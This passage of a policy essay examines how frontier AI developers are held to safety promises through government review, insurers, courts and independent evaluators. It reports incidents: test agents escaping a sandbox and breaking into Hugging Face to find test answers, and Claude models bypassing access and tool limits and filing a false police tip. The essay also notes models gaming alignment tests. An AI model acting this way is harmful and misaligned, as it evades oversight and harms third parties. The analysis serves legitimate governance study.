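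The leading Chinese developers are the largest gap in coverage. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American organisation that evaluates models, compares the published policies of twelve companies, including one in South Korea and one in the United Arab Emirates, but none in China. Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer, and Mistral AI, a French company, are not on the list, although both signed commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit that included publishing such a policy. The number of companies that sign a commitment can therefore exceed the number that carry it out.

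Even a signatory that wants to keep its promise may find that it can't do so without falling too far behind a rival that hasn't signed and is rushing.

### Government review before release

The third arrangement involves the state much more directly. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out how its review scheme is supposed to work. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model under development qualifies. It may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners.

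The word "may" matters because the order rules out using this scheme to create compulsory licensing or require permission before release. Officials had earlier considered a 90-day review, according to Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*. In May, before the order, Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before public release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

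On paper, then, the scheme can give the government excellent information about participating companies but no power over the rest. In practice, companies had reason to think refusing would be risky. In June, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), the government effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by subjecting them to export controls. It then worked with Anthropic to strengthen their security before they returned. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, wrote that the shutdown lasted nineteen days. She thought developers were probably cooperating because resisting would hurt them more.

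This was clout, and it came from an existing law. Anthropic's customers lost access to the models regardless of what the company had promised. The episode supports Mulgan's premise more strongly than either of the declarations does, because public power changed what a leading company could sell. But export controls are poorly suited to this job. They govern what foreigners may receive, so they reach a model offered to the whole world much more easily than one that an American company uses only internally. The review has a similar limit, since its 30 days are tied to a planned release and a model can cause harm in testing long before that.

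A president who can decide case by case may also treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife together gave $25 million in 2025 to a political action committee aligned with Trump. Companies and the public might want fixed rules because of donations like this, though this one does not show that OpenAI received favours.

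The White House has kept the rules secret. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected, according to Fortune, that a country can't regulate such important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published test of hacking ability could help hackers or let developers train for it. De Mooy pointed out, though, that the United States has long published the thresholds at which encryption or computer hardware falls under export control, while keeping the assessment methods classified. AI developers could likewise know in advance whether a model would need review. She also wanted a firm deadline, written reasons and an appeal to another authority. About 100 organisations had early access to models by August, and nobody had published how the government chose them.

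### Pressure from insurers, customers and suppliers

A private body can bind reluctant companies if it controls something they can't do without. Since the mid-2000s, for example, the payment card networks have required businesses that take cards to meet a common data security standard, which no legislature had to write. The networks can fine the banks that process a shop's payments, the banks can pass the fine on, and a shop that persistently refuses to comply may lose the ability to take cards. So the premise that private initiatives cannot bind a reluctant company is too strong as a general rule, and the case for a commission depends on whether anyone has similar control over something AI companies need.

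Computing power is probably the closest match. A cloud provider could make independent testing a condition of renting its machines and could cut off a customer within hours. In January 2021, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler, which was offline for about a month until it found another host. This pressure would work best on small developers. Google runs its own data centres and designs its own chips, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft all have stakes in developers they would have to police. If the providers agreed jointly to refuse a customer, they might also face the same risk under competition law as developers who make a pact.

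Insurers have a more direct interest in safety because they pay for accidents. They can inspect a customer, charge more for bad practice or refuse cover. In the 1890s, American fire insurers helped pay for the electrical testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark is still on many household appliances. Those insurers had many past fires to learn from, whereas a disaster caused by frontier AI might have no precedent and might affect thousands of policyholders at once, which makes it very hard to price. Insurers can exclude such a risk from their policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harms from generative AI. A developer without cover can carry on unless the law requires insurance, as it does for cars in most places, so insurers' power over reluctant companies would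 depend largely on legislatures.

Large customers can demand tests or audits before they buy, and governments are among the largest. TechTarget questioned whether review under the executive order would really be voluntary for companies that sell to federal agencies or hope to. Government demands could also affect a developer's other models, since it may find testing every model easier than maintaining a separate one for the government. But customer demands have little effect on a developer that earns its money from consumers or gives its models away. Customers also put their own interests first. A bank will care whether a model leaks its data, but it has less reason to pay more for a model that is slightly less likely to help a stranger build a weapon. And a customer that has built its services around one model may not be able to credibly threaten to leave.

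Investors can withhold money, and they can vote out directors if they have enough votes. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so the other shareholders can't overrule him. Investors also profit when a company beats its competitors, and many will prefer speed unless safety failures become expensive, which depends partly on the courts.

### What courts can do without a new institution

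Courts have most of the powers that the voluntary arrangements lack. A company can be sued without having signed anything, and it can't leave a court's jurisdiction while it does business there. Judges can order it to hand over documents, pay damages and stop a harmful practice.

American state attorneys general can sue companies under their states' consumer protection laws without waiting for Congress, for example if a developer presents a chatbot as safe for children when it is not. But such a suit concerns harm to users and what the company told them, and a state could win without changing how the developer tests its next model.

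A class action over the Hugging Face hack bears more directly on the dangers of frontier AI. Duball describes a complaint that OpenAI violated a California law against unauthorised computer access and that its agents' autonomy is no defence. If that argument succeeds, every developer selling in California will have a new reason to contain its agents. Anthropic has already warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its stock market listing.

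Liability works best when victims can identify who harmed them and the company can pay. The economist Steven Shavell explained in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that companies take too little care if they might escape a lawsuit or could never pay for the whole harm. Suppose a precaution lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point, preventing $10 billion in expected harm. A company with $200 billion in assets can't lose more than that, so the precaution saves it at most $2 billion in expected damages, or $1 billion if the victims have only an even chance of winning.

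The company would therefore reject the precaution if it cost $3 billion, although it is worth more than three times that to society as a whole. Insurance wouldn't necessarily solve this, since a company has little reason to insure against damages it could never be made to pay. A regulator could require the precaution before anyone was hurt, if it had the legal power and knew enough to tell that the precaution was worth the cost.

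## Whether outsiders can believe what companies promise

Where no law requires a precaution, outsiders may have only a company's promise that it will take one. Mulgan's argument assumes that such promises aren't very credible. But some are more credible than others, and this depends as much on how a company makes a promise as on how honest the company is.

### When a promise is believable

Outsiders learn something from a promise when a dishonest company would lose more by making it than an honest one would. A carmaker that offers a ten-year warranty must pay for every breakdown, so the warranty costs a maker of unreliable cars more than a maker of reliable ones. A careless developer can sign a general statement about AI safety as easily as a careful one, so the signature alone doesn't help outsiders tell them apart.

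A company can also make a promise hard to reverse. In 2019 Facebook committed $130 million to an irrevocable trust to pay for the Oversight Board, a panel that reviews the company's decisions on which posts to remove. Facebook could still reject the board's general recommendations, but it could not take the money back after a ruling it disliked. Anthropic's guarantee to stop training was easier to undo because the company could rewrite its own policy.

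Most promises about AI safety cost little to make and are easy to drop, so belief in them has to rest on checking. As with the inspector who might miss a rushing company, what counts is the expected penalty. If a company would gain g by breaking a promise, and has a chance q of getting caught and losing F (in customers and staff as well as fines), then on profit alone it will keep the promise when

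q × F ≥ g

Suppose skipping a month of tests is worth $50 million to a company, and getting caught would cost it $200 million. If the probability of getting caught, q, is 0.1, the expected loss is $20 million and the company skips the tests. If q is 0.4, the expected loss is $80 million and it runs them. The company's promise to run the tests becomes believable once q exceeds 0.25. The promise can also stop being believable even if the company's leaders and their values stay the same. If a rival catches up and skipping the tests becomes worth $100 million, a q of 0.4 is no longer enough.

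The checks also have to be accurate, because an evaluator that catches many offenders can still fail to deter them if it wrongly accuses many innocent companies. Suppose outsiders have a probability f of wrongly accusing a company that kept its promise, and a false accusation costs the company F, as much as a correct one. Keeping the promise now has an expected cost of f × F, so the condition becomes (q − f) × F ≥ g. With g back at $50 million, q at 0.4 and f at 0.2, breaking the promise adds only $40 million to the expected loss, so the company skips the tests.

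People can doubt a safety claim because they distrust the company's motives, or because nobody can prove the claim true or false. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) raised the first doubt, objecting that the companies racing to build the most powerful AI also evaluate its safety, decide which failures matter and choose what the public should know. Giving the evaluation to someone with no stake in the result would remove that conflict of interest.

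In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worried that talk of verifying and auditing is premature. She wrote that companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on alignment tests only because its training taught it to game them. Cotra works for the evaluator METR, so she is acknowledging the limits of her own field. A public commission would face the same difficulties, whatever its legal powers, so it would not necessarily produce proof.

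### The 2023 White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, seven companies made a set of promises to the Biden White House. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The signatories promised to:

1. test their models by attacking them, known as red-teaming
2. share information about risks with each other and with governments
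3. protect model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy of the model
4. reward outsiders who report flaws
5. mark AI-generated audio and images
6. publish what their models can and can't do
7. research risks to society
8. apply AI to society's greatest challenges

Ee and O'Brien noted at the time, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, that the commitments did not explain how red-teaming results would affect a decision to release a model. A company could find something alarming, release the model anyway and still have kept its promise to test. The White House also set up no way to monitor compliance.

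Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did the monitoring themselves in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence that it had met them. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (about 76%) and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

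OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple bottom with 13%. The average was 54% according to the published paper's abstract, 53.3% according to its results section and 52% in Wang and colleagues' preprint, differences too small to affect any conclusion. Some of the results for particular promises are harder to interpret than they look:

| Promise | Result | Why the score may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% on average | Eight companies made no such models and got full marks anyway |
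| Join a forum for sharing information | All 16 companies | All had joined the same government consortium, whatever they shared there |
| Share information with governments | Only OpenAI and Anthropic | Other companies may have shared information privately |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% on average, eight companies at zero | Some companies had reward schemes but didn't say whether these covered AI |
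| Secure model weights | 17% on average, eleven companies at zero | Companies have security reasons for keeping quiet |

The abstract gives the average as 17%, but the results section gives 22.9%. The lower number must be closer to the truth. Eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five satisfied all three indicators, so the average can't be higher than about 21%.

The study's main limit is that it scored what companies disclosed, not what they did. A company that guarded its model weights well but said nothing about it got a zero, even though only the sixth commitment promised any public reporting. Some points were also too easy to get. Meta got one for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues pointed out that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The average score of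 54% therefore means that a diligent outsider, after reading hundreds of documents, could confirm only about half of what companies had promised, not that companies broke nearly half their promises. This weakens the credibility of the promises even if every company kept them, because outsiders would have been unlikely to catch one that didn't.

The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched five days after making their promises in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The six members averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The forum may have helped, since it published technical reports partly to make such commitments easier to carry out.

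But the members were also among the richest signatories, signed in the first group, and build the kind of model the commitments covered. Such companies would probably have published more than other signatories even without the forum. The scoring also slightly favoured members, because one indicator was for a forum that shares information on risks, and companies earned it largely by belonging to this one. That accounts for at most 3 of the 34 percentage points between the groups. Comparing what Amazon and Meta published before and after they joined would be a better test of the forum's influence, though still a weak one with only two companies.

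A broader scoring a year later was less encouraging. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* rates AI developers out of 100 for how much they disclose about their data, their models and the models' effects. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall reflects new questions and the addition of more secretive companies, and the index doesn't measure whether companies kept particular promises. Still, the results don't support the hope that companies would steadily become easier to check.

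### What evaluators want before they move in

In September 2026 several chief executives, including Amodei, Altman and Musk, called for outside organisations to work inside AI companies and evaluate them there. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, answered within days with an open letter. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton among its signatories and sets five conditions:

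1. No frontier company may own or govern an evaluator, give it other significant business or make its pay depend on its findings.
2. Each company should admit several evaluators with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and should be able to speak directly to the company's board. The company may delay or cut passages only for a limited time and for a short list of reasons, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
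4. Evaluators need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding, when their findings are unflattering.
5. They should have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, including candid private conversations with staff.

Another letter from the same autumn, *Trust Needs Evidence*, also called for independent evaluation. The first and fourth conditions in the forum's letter deal mainly with motive, and the fifth with proof. The third matters for both, because a finding can't change what outsiders believe if the company keeps it private.

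Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. The concern is reasonable, and the forum's letter allows for it. But if the company decides what counts as a secret, readers can't tell whether a deletion protects a training method or hides an embarrassing result. Someone outside the company would have to see the full report and rule on each deletion.

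METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face hack worked within this kind of limit. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions, and took no payment. OpenAI agreed to seven questions in advance and had the right to redact the report, but the investigators stated that it had cut nothing important to their conclusions. They found that the agents had broken in to find out about a check on their answers that OpenAI never ran. An outside inquiry can evidently learn and publish a good deal on these terms. But readers have to trust METR's judgment that the cuts didn't matter, which is better than trusting OpenAI's only if METR is more trustworthy.

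METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports offer a partial remedy. When METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument about the dangers of automating AI research, it published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report, and explained how the two differed. Readers could then see whether METR's judgement had shifted after Anthropic responded.

In October Anthropic began giving a METR team the employee-like access that Amodei had promised. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explained that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators are to examine the material and publish their reasoned conclusions instead. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questioned whether this will amount to meaningful oversight. METR still can't delay a release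 if Anthropic disagrees with its conclusions.

These are among the better arrangements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) judged that even the best outside assessments of AI lacked features standard in more established industries, such as auditors who draw extensively on non-public information. It proposed four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous verification that would hold up even if someone tried to deceive the auditor. The six-day assessment at OpenAI, which covered seven agreed questions, looks much closer to the lowest level than to the highest.

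Researchers without an invitation have less to work with. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *State of Independent Technology Research 2026* (2026) surveyed the coalition's members and found that 72% of independent AI researchers regard developers' lack of transparency as a major barrier. Its members are probably more frustrated than most researchers, but a Stanford HAI policy brief that examined the companies themselves found that none of the seven leading developers it assessed offered comprehensive protections for outside research. A researcher who probes a model for flaws may therefore risk losing the account they need for the work.

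### Who pays the evaluators and who checks them

Anthropic also hired the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Anthropic pays for the work itself, although Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that it thought pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies had also announced a joint business group in December 2025 to help other firms adopt Claude, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff. If that partnership continues, it looks like the "other significant commercial business" that the forum's letter would rule out. It is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own statement that an evaluator shouldn't depend financially on the company it evaluates. Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but the people who run the partnership would still have a reason to keep Anthropic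 satisfied.

The White House accord also promises outside audits, but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that it doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that designed its safety controls to assess them, or choose a scope too narrow to cover the serious risks. Desai wants auditors to disclose their business ties, face independent quality review and, where appropriate, hold accreditation. Such rules might shut out small non-profit evaluators. They would also benefit Desai's firm, which sells accredited AI audits, but her description of the gap doesn't depend on that interest.

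There is good evidence that how auditors are paid affects what they report, though it comes from pollution control rather than AI. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). For a random group of factories, they assigned the auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid the auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the legal limit, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less.

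This supports Anthropic's preference for pooled funding, but the experiment changed several things at once, so pooled payment alone might achieve less. AI evaluations are also harder to check: a second inspector can repeat a smokestack reading, but nobody can yet repeat a measurement of whether a model would act against its developers. According to the Frontier Model Forum, without technical standards, evaluators structure their research so differently that their results are hard to compare. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported doubts about both the state of this science and the evaluators' independence.

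Non-profit evaluators have conflicts of interest too. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced the financial and career ties around members of the AI Evaluator Forum. According to the paper, billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, those charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all of them. For example, Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, one of the organisations discussed in the paper, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Bak-Coleman applied a test from METR's own rules, which asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew every conflict would trust the assessment materially less. He asked readers to imagine the same connections around oil or tobacco companies.

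The comparison is fair as far as appearances go, but Bak-Coleman offers no example of an evaluator softening a finding. It is also unclear in which direction the funding would bias evaluators. Many of the donors became interested in AI because they feared a catastrophe, and they might welcome an alarming result more than a reassuring one. A bias towards alarm would also damage credibility, so the forum's request for several evaluators makes more sense if they have different funders. Few organisations can currently do this work, and experience at an AI company is one of the main ways to learn it. Banning everyone with such experience would leave independent evaluators who often lacked the necessary expertise.

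The forum has a written standard for independence, called AEF-1, which METR, SecureBio and another evaluator, Transluce, have begun to use. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, a second post by Bak-Coleman (2026), lists gaps in it. The standard's employment check misses people who recently left the company being evaluated, once consulted for it or are waiting for a job offer from it. Donors to an evaluator can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Better drafting could close most of these gaps, but not the one he describes around future access, because an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to go easy on the company whatever the standard requires. Gujarat's auditors escaped that pressure because the factories no longer chose them. For AI evaluators to escape it, they would need a law that requires companies to admit them, or at least a binding agreement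 that lets someone other than the company choose the evaluator.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend on employees who will talk to them. According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in October 2026 for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

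The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts may be partly true. Someone whose job is to brief an evaluator can still share something the company had good reason to withhold, and a company can enforce a real rule more harshly against people who annoy it. Outsiders can't tell which happened, because OpenAI holds the evidence from the investigation and chose what to announce. Whoever is right, the incident may make evaluation harder. Researchers at any company who see colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over an evaluator will probably say less to the next one, which would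 make broken promises harder to discover.

The forum doesn't fully deal with this in its letter. It asks for candid conversations with staff but demands protection from retaliation only for the evaluators. California's frontier AI law protects certain safety employees who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers, but not to organisations like METR. Companies could reduce the risk to both sides by writing down in advance what employees may tell an evaluator and letting someone outside the company hear any dispute.

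### What a weak promise can still do

Even voluntary promises that nobody should rely on can, like Anthropic's early thresholds, show what is wrong with a rule before a legislature makes it binding. The 2023 commitments were so vague that two careful readers disagreed on almost a quarter of the scores. Wang and colleagues recommended commitments that state what would count as success, suit each company's business and require public evidence. They found that the White House had already done some of this in 2024, when its commitments on nonconsensual sexual images gave Meta and Microsoft different duties suited to their platforms.

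A promise also gives critics something definite to complain about. Google signed commitments on frontier AI at the Seoul summit in 2024, and the following year it released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before it published detailed safety information. TIME reported that British lawmakers accused Google in an open letter of a "failure to honour" its promises. Google answered that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that outside testers, including the British government's AI institute, had checked the model. Because Google had signed the Seoul commitments, the lawmakers could accuse it of breaking its word, rather than say only that they would have liked the information sooner. But nobody had the authority to decide whether the accusation was correct.

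Promises can outlast laws and orders. President Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, while the 2023 commitments remained formally in place. The companies had said they would follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force. In 2023, Ee and O'Brien could not tell whether such promises would become a basis for regulation or an obstacle to it. The record since then fits either view, because the promises gave later drafters something to improve on but also gave legislators who preferred to wait a reason to do so.

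Courts may give the written record more force. *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over 80 incidents in which the state says the company lost control of its AI, including the Hugging Face breach. A suit like this can raise both q and F for every developer. Precise promises also give plaintiffs more to cite against a company, so its lawyers have a good reason to keep them vague.

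## How one company's failure lowers trust in all of them

When outsiders can't tell which companies keep their promises, one company's failure may lower trust in the others. Mulgan treats this loss of trust as a harm, but it is a harm only if the other companies deserved the trust.

In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC and in later work, the philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguished trust from trustworthiness. Trust is an attitude that people have towards someone. Trustworthiness means that the person or company they trust is reliable, honest and competent at the task in question. Bernard Madoff's clients trusted him with their savings and would have been much better off trusting him less. O'Neill therefore wanted people to trust the trustworthy and no one else, and she rejected the common aim of building more trust.

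Trusting AI too much is as much a failure as trusting it too little. A patient who takes the wrong dose because a chatbot suggested it has trusted too much, and so has a company that lets an agent run its accounts without checking the work. An advertising campaign that made everyone think better of AI companies without changing how the companies behave would lead to more of these mistakes. To decide which companies to trust, people need evidence of which ones are careful.

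### Why people judge companies together

Suppose an AI product from a careful company is worth 10 to a customer, and one from a careless company is worth −20. The customer can't tell which companies are careful but thinks a share s of them are. A product picked at random then has an expected value of 10s − 20(1 − s), or 30s − 20, which is positive only when s is above two thirds.

A customer who thinks 70% of the companies are careful will use any of their products, including those of the careless 30%. If a scandal lowers the estimate to 60%, the customer will avoid all the companies, including the careful majority. The customer's trust is badly placed both before and after the scandal. An inspector who could reliably identify the careful companies would let the customer use their products and avoid the others.

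Economists call the public's opinion of a whole group its collective reputation. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) gives the standard model of how it forms and why it lasts. Outsiders see each member's record only imperfectly, so they also judge it by the group's past behaviour. A member therefore gains less from behaving well when outsiders judge it largely by the group.

A bad reputation can therefore outlive the people who caused it. Members who took part in an old scandal have stained records and little to gain from behaving well now. Outsiders can't reliably tell newcomers from these older members, so the newcomers get little credit for behaving well, and some stop doing so. By the time the original offenders have left, the newcomers have given outsiders fresh reasons for distrust. Tirole described the newcomers as suffering from "an original sin of their elders". He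 also worked out when a group can rebuild its reputation, which in his model may take a long period of good behaviour.

His model was about individuals in an organisation, and later researchers extended it to companies in an industry. It may fit frontier AI less well than most industries, because frontier AI has only a few leading developers and many people know them by name. But the public can't see how well each company tests its models or contains its agents, so people's impressions of the brands may be a poor guide to safety.

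### Who pays to protect a shared reputation

Suppose five equal companies share a reputational loss of 100 whenever one of them has a serious failure, so each bears 20. One company could prevent its own failure by spending 30 on a precaution. This would save the group 100, for a net gain of 70. But it would save the company itself only 20, so the company is better off by 10 if it skips the precaution.

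If all five companies are in this position and skip the precaution, there are five failures, and each company loses 20 from each failure, or 100 altogether. If all five had taken the precaution, each would have paid only 30. This has the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma over testing, and it arises even though every company cares about its reputation.

With three companies instead of five, each would bear about 33, and the precaution would be worth taking. It would also be worth taking if the public put more than 30% of the loss on the company at fault. So better information about who is careless lets careful companies keep their customers and gives careless ones a reason to improve.

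The companies could also split the cost of the precaution. Each would pay 6 and save 20. But even this would require a small institution to collect the money and check that the company at risk had spent it properly.

### What happened to chemical companies

*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) tested whether industrial accidents hurt companies that had nothing to do with them. In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The American chemical industry responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which began issuing rules for its members in late 1989. Among other things, they required companies to tell nearby communities about the risks of their plants.

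The sample covered 735 companies with chemical operations between 1980 and 2000. Barnett and King searched news reports for accidents that had injured or killed someone and identified 92, leaving out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each accident, they compared the change in the other companies' share prices over five days with the change they would have expected from the movement of the whole market. For example, if a share that normally moves with the market falls by 0.5% while the market rises by 1%, it has done 1.5 percentage points worse than expected.

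| Period | Typical loss to other companies in the same line of business after an average accident |
|---|---|
| 1980 to 1984, before Bhopal | About 0.3% |
| 1985 to 1989, between Bhopal and the programme | About 1.1% |
| 1990 to 2000, after the programme began | Negligible |

Over the whole period, companies that had accidents lost an average of 1.0% of their share value. So in the years after Bhopal, a company could expect to lose roughly as much from a competitor's accident as companies lost, on average, from their own. Assuming that five companies share a loss equally is a simplification, but a plausible one for an industry in crisis.

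When a member of the programme had an accident, it did less damage to other companies, including those that had never joined. Barnett and King thought this was probably because members had explained their risks in advance, so a later accident gave people less new information, but they didn't measure how much members actually communicated. Membership gave a company no extra protection when another company had an accident.

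Something other than Responsible Care could have caused the improvement. Barnett and King tested whether memories of Bhopal had faded, and found that the time since the disaster had no significant effect. American law also began to require many plants to report their toxic releases from 1987, which could have reassured investors, but that would not easily explain why the improvement was concentrated in accidents at member companies. The evidence that accidents hurt innocent companies is fairly good, while the evidence that Responsible Care reduced the harm is a little weaker because it comes from one programme in one industry.

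Share prices also measure what investors expect companies to earn, which is different from what the public thinks of them. Investors may sell because they expect customers to leave, but also because they expect stricter regulation or more expensive insurance. One manager whom Barnett and King quote said that after Bhopal, insurers were ready to treat even harmless chemical operations as dangerous.

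The result is also less reassuring in O'Neill's terms than it was for shareholders. Earlier studies found that the programme's members didn't cut pollution faster than other companies, so the programme may have improved the industry's reputation more than its conduct. An AI industry body could do the same, in which case a recovery in trust wouldn't be evidence that the models were safer.

### The breach of Hugging Face

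When Hugging Face reported the breach in mid-July 2026, it knew that an autonomous AI agent was responsible but not which model. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models responsible were its own, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had been testing their hacking abilities and had deliberately reduced their tendency to refuse such tasks.

The test environment had no direct internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages, then moved through OpenAI's research systems until they reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test and broke in using stolen credentials and more such flaws. OpenAI said that its security team had noticed the activity, but Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion and begun an investigation by the time the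 two teams made contact.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed a similar problem. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), several of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic said this happened because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

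AI companies build similar systems in similar ways, so a failure at one is evidence about the others. Someone who heard about OpenAI's models on 21 July and concluded that other companies probably had trouble containing theirs would have been right about at least one of them. Some of the trust that uninvolved companies lose after a scandal is therefore trust that people should never have had. The loss is unfair only where it exceeds what people can reasonably infer from the failure, and nobody has separated the fair and unfair losses for AI.

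### The false tip in Philadelphia

The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October were smaller. In Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, the company sorted them into four kinds:

- Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw.
- It submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have.
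- It worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits on the tool it used to fetch web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the security incidents it had reported in July and September. It also cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

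The case that drew the most attention involved a website for tips about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes how Anthropic asked a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model filled in the site's form as if it might have information about a real killing. The police learned of this only on 7 October, when Anthropic told them. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them.

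| | Breach of Hugging Face | False tip in Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| When it happened | July 2026 | 18 July 2026 |
| Who noticed it | Hugging Face and OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Who made it public | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Anthropic and the police |
| Time until the affected organisation knew whose model it was | About a week | Nearly twelve weeks |
| Harm | Intruders inside a company's live systems | A false report that no detective acted on |

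The public could easily never have heard about the Philadelphia incident. Nobody outside Anthropic had noticed the tip, and a company that never searched its records, or searched them and kept quiet, would have avoided the bad press. Someone who judges companies by the number of headlines about them may therefore think worst of the company that discloses most. The usual remedy is to require every company to report the same kinds of incident, so that honest companies no longer stand out for disclosing theirs.

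Small incidents can also have large effects when a technology is new. Barnett and King quote the psychologists Paul Slovic and Elke Weber, who observed that a train crash may disturb society relatively little because people understand trains, while a minor mishap in an unfamiliar system can look like a warning of disaster. A false tip that ended up in a spam folder became national news because of what it suggested about AI agents with more important jobs.

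### Did opinion of the other companies fall?

Some of the reaction treated the companies as a group. The Associated Press called the false tip "the latest example" of AI models acting in unintended ways, then described incidents that OpenAI had disclosed in September. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the breach as an example of why the country needed it. Their bill would apply to large developers in general, including companies that had nothing to do with the breach. So a failure can cost competitors money, through the expense of complying, even if the public doesn't think less of them.

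Other companies behaved as if they had something at stake. Fortune (2026) wrote that nearly everyone in the AI industry was pressing OpenAI to share what it had learned. In September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the proposed standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) linked the plan to rising fears about AI. Chemical companies also organised after Bhopal, but protecting a shared reputation may not be the only motive for such efforts. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

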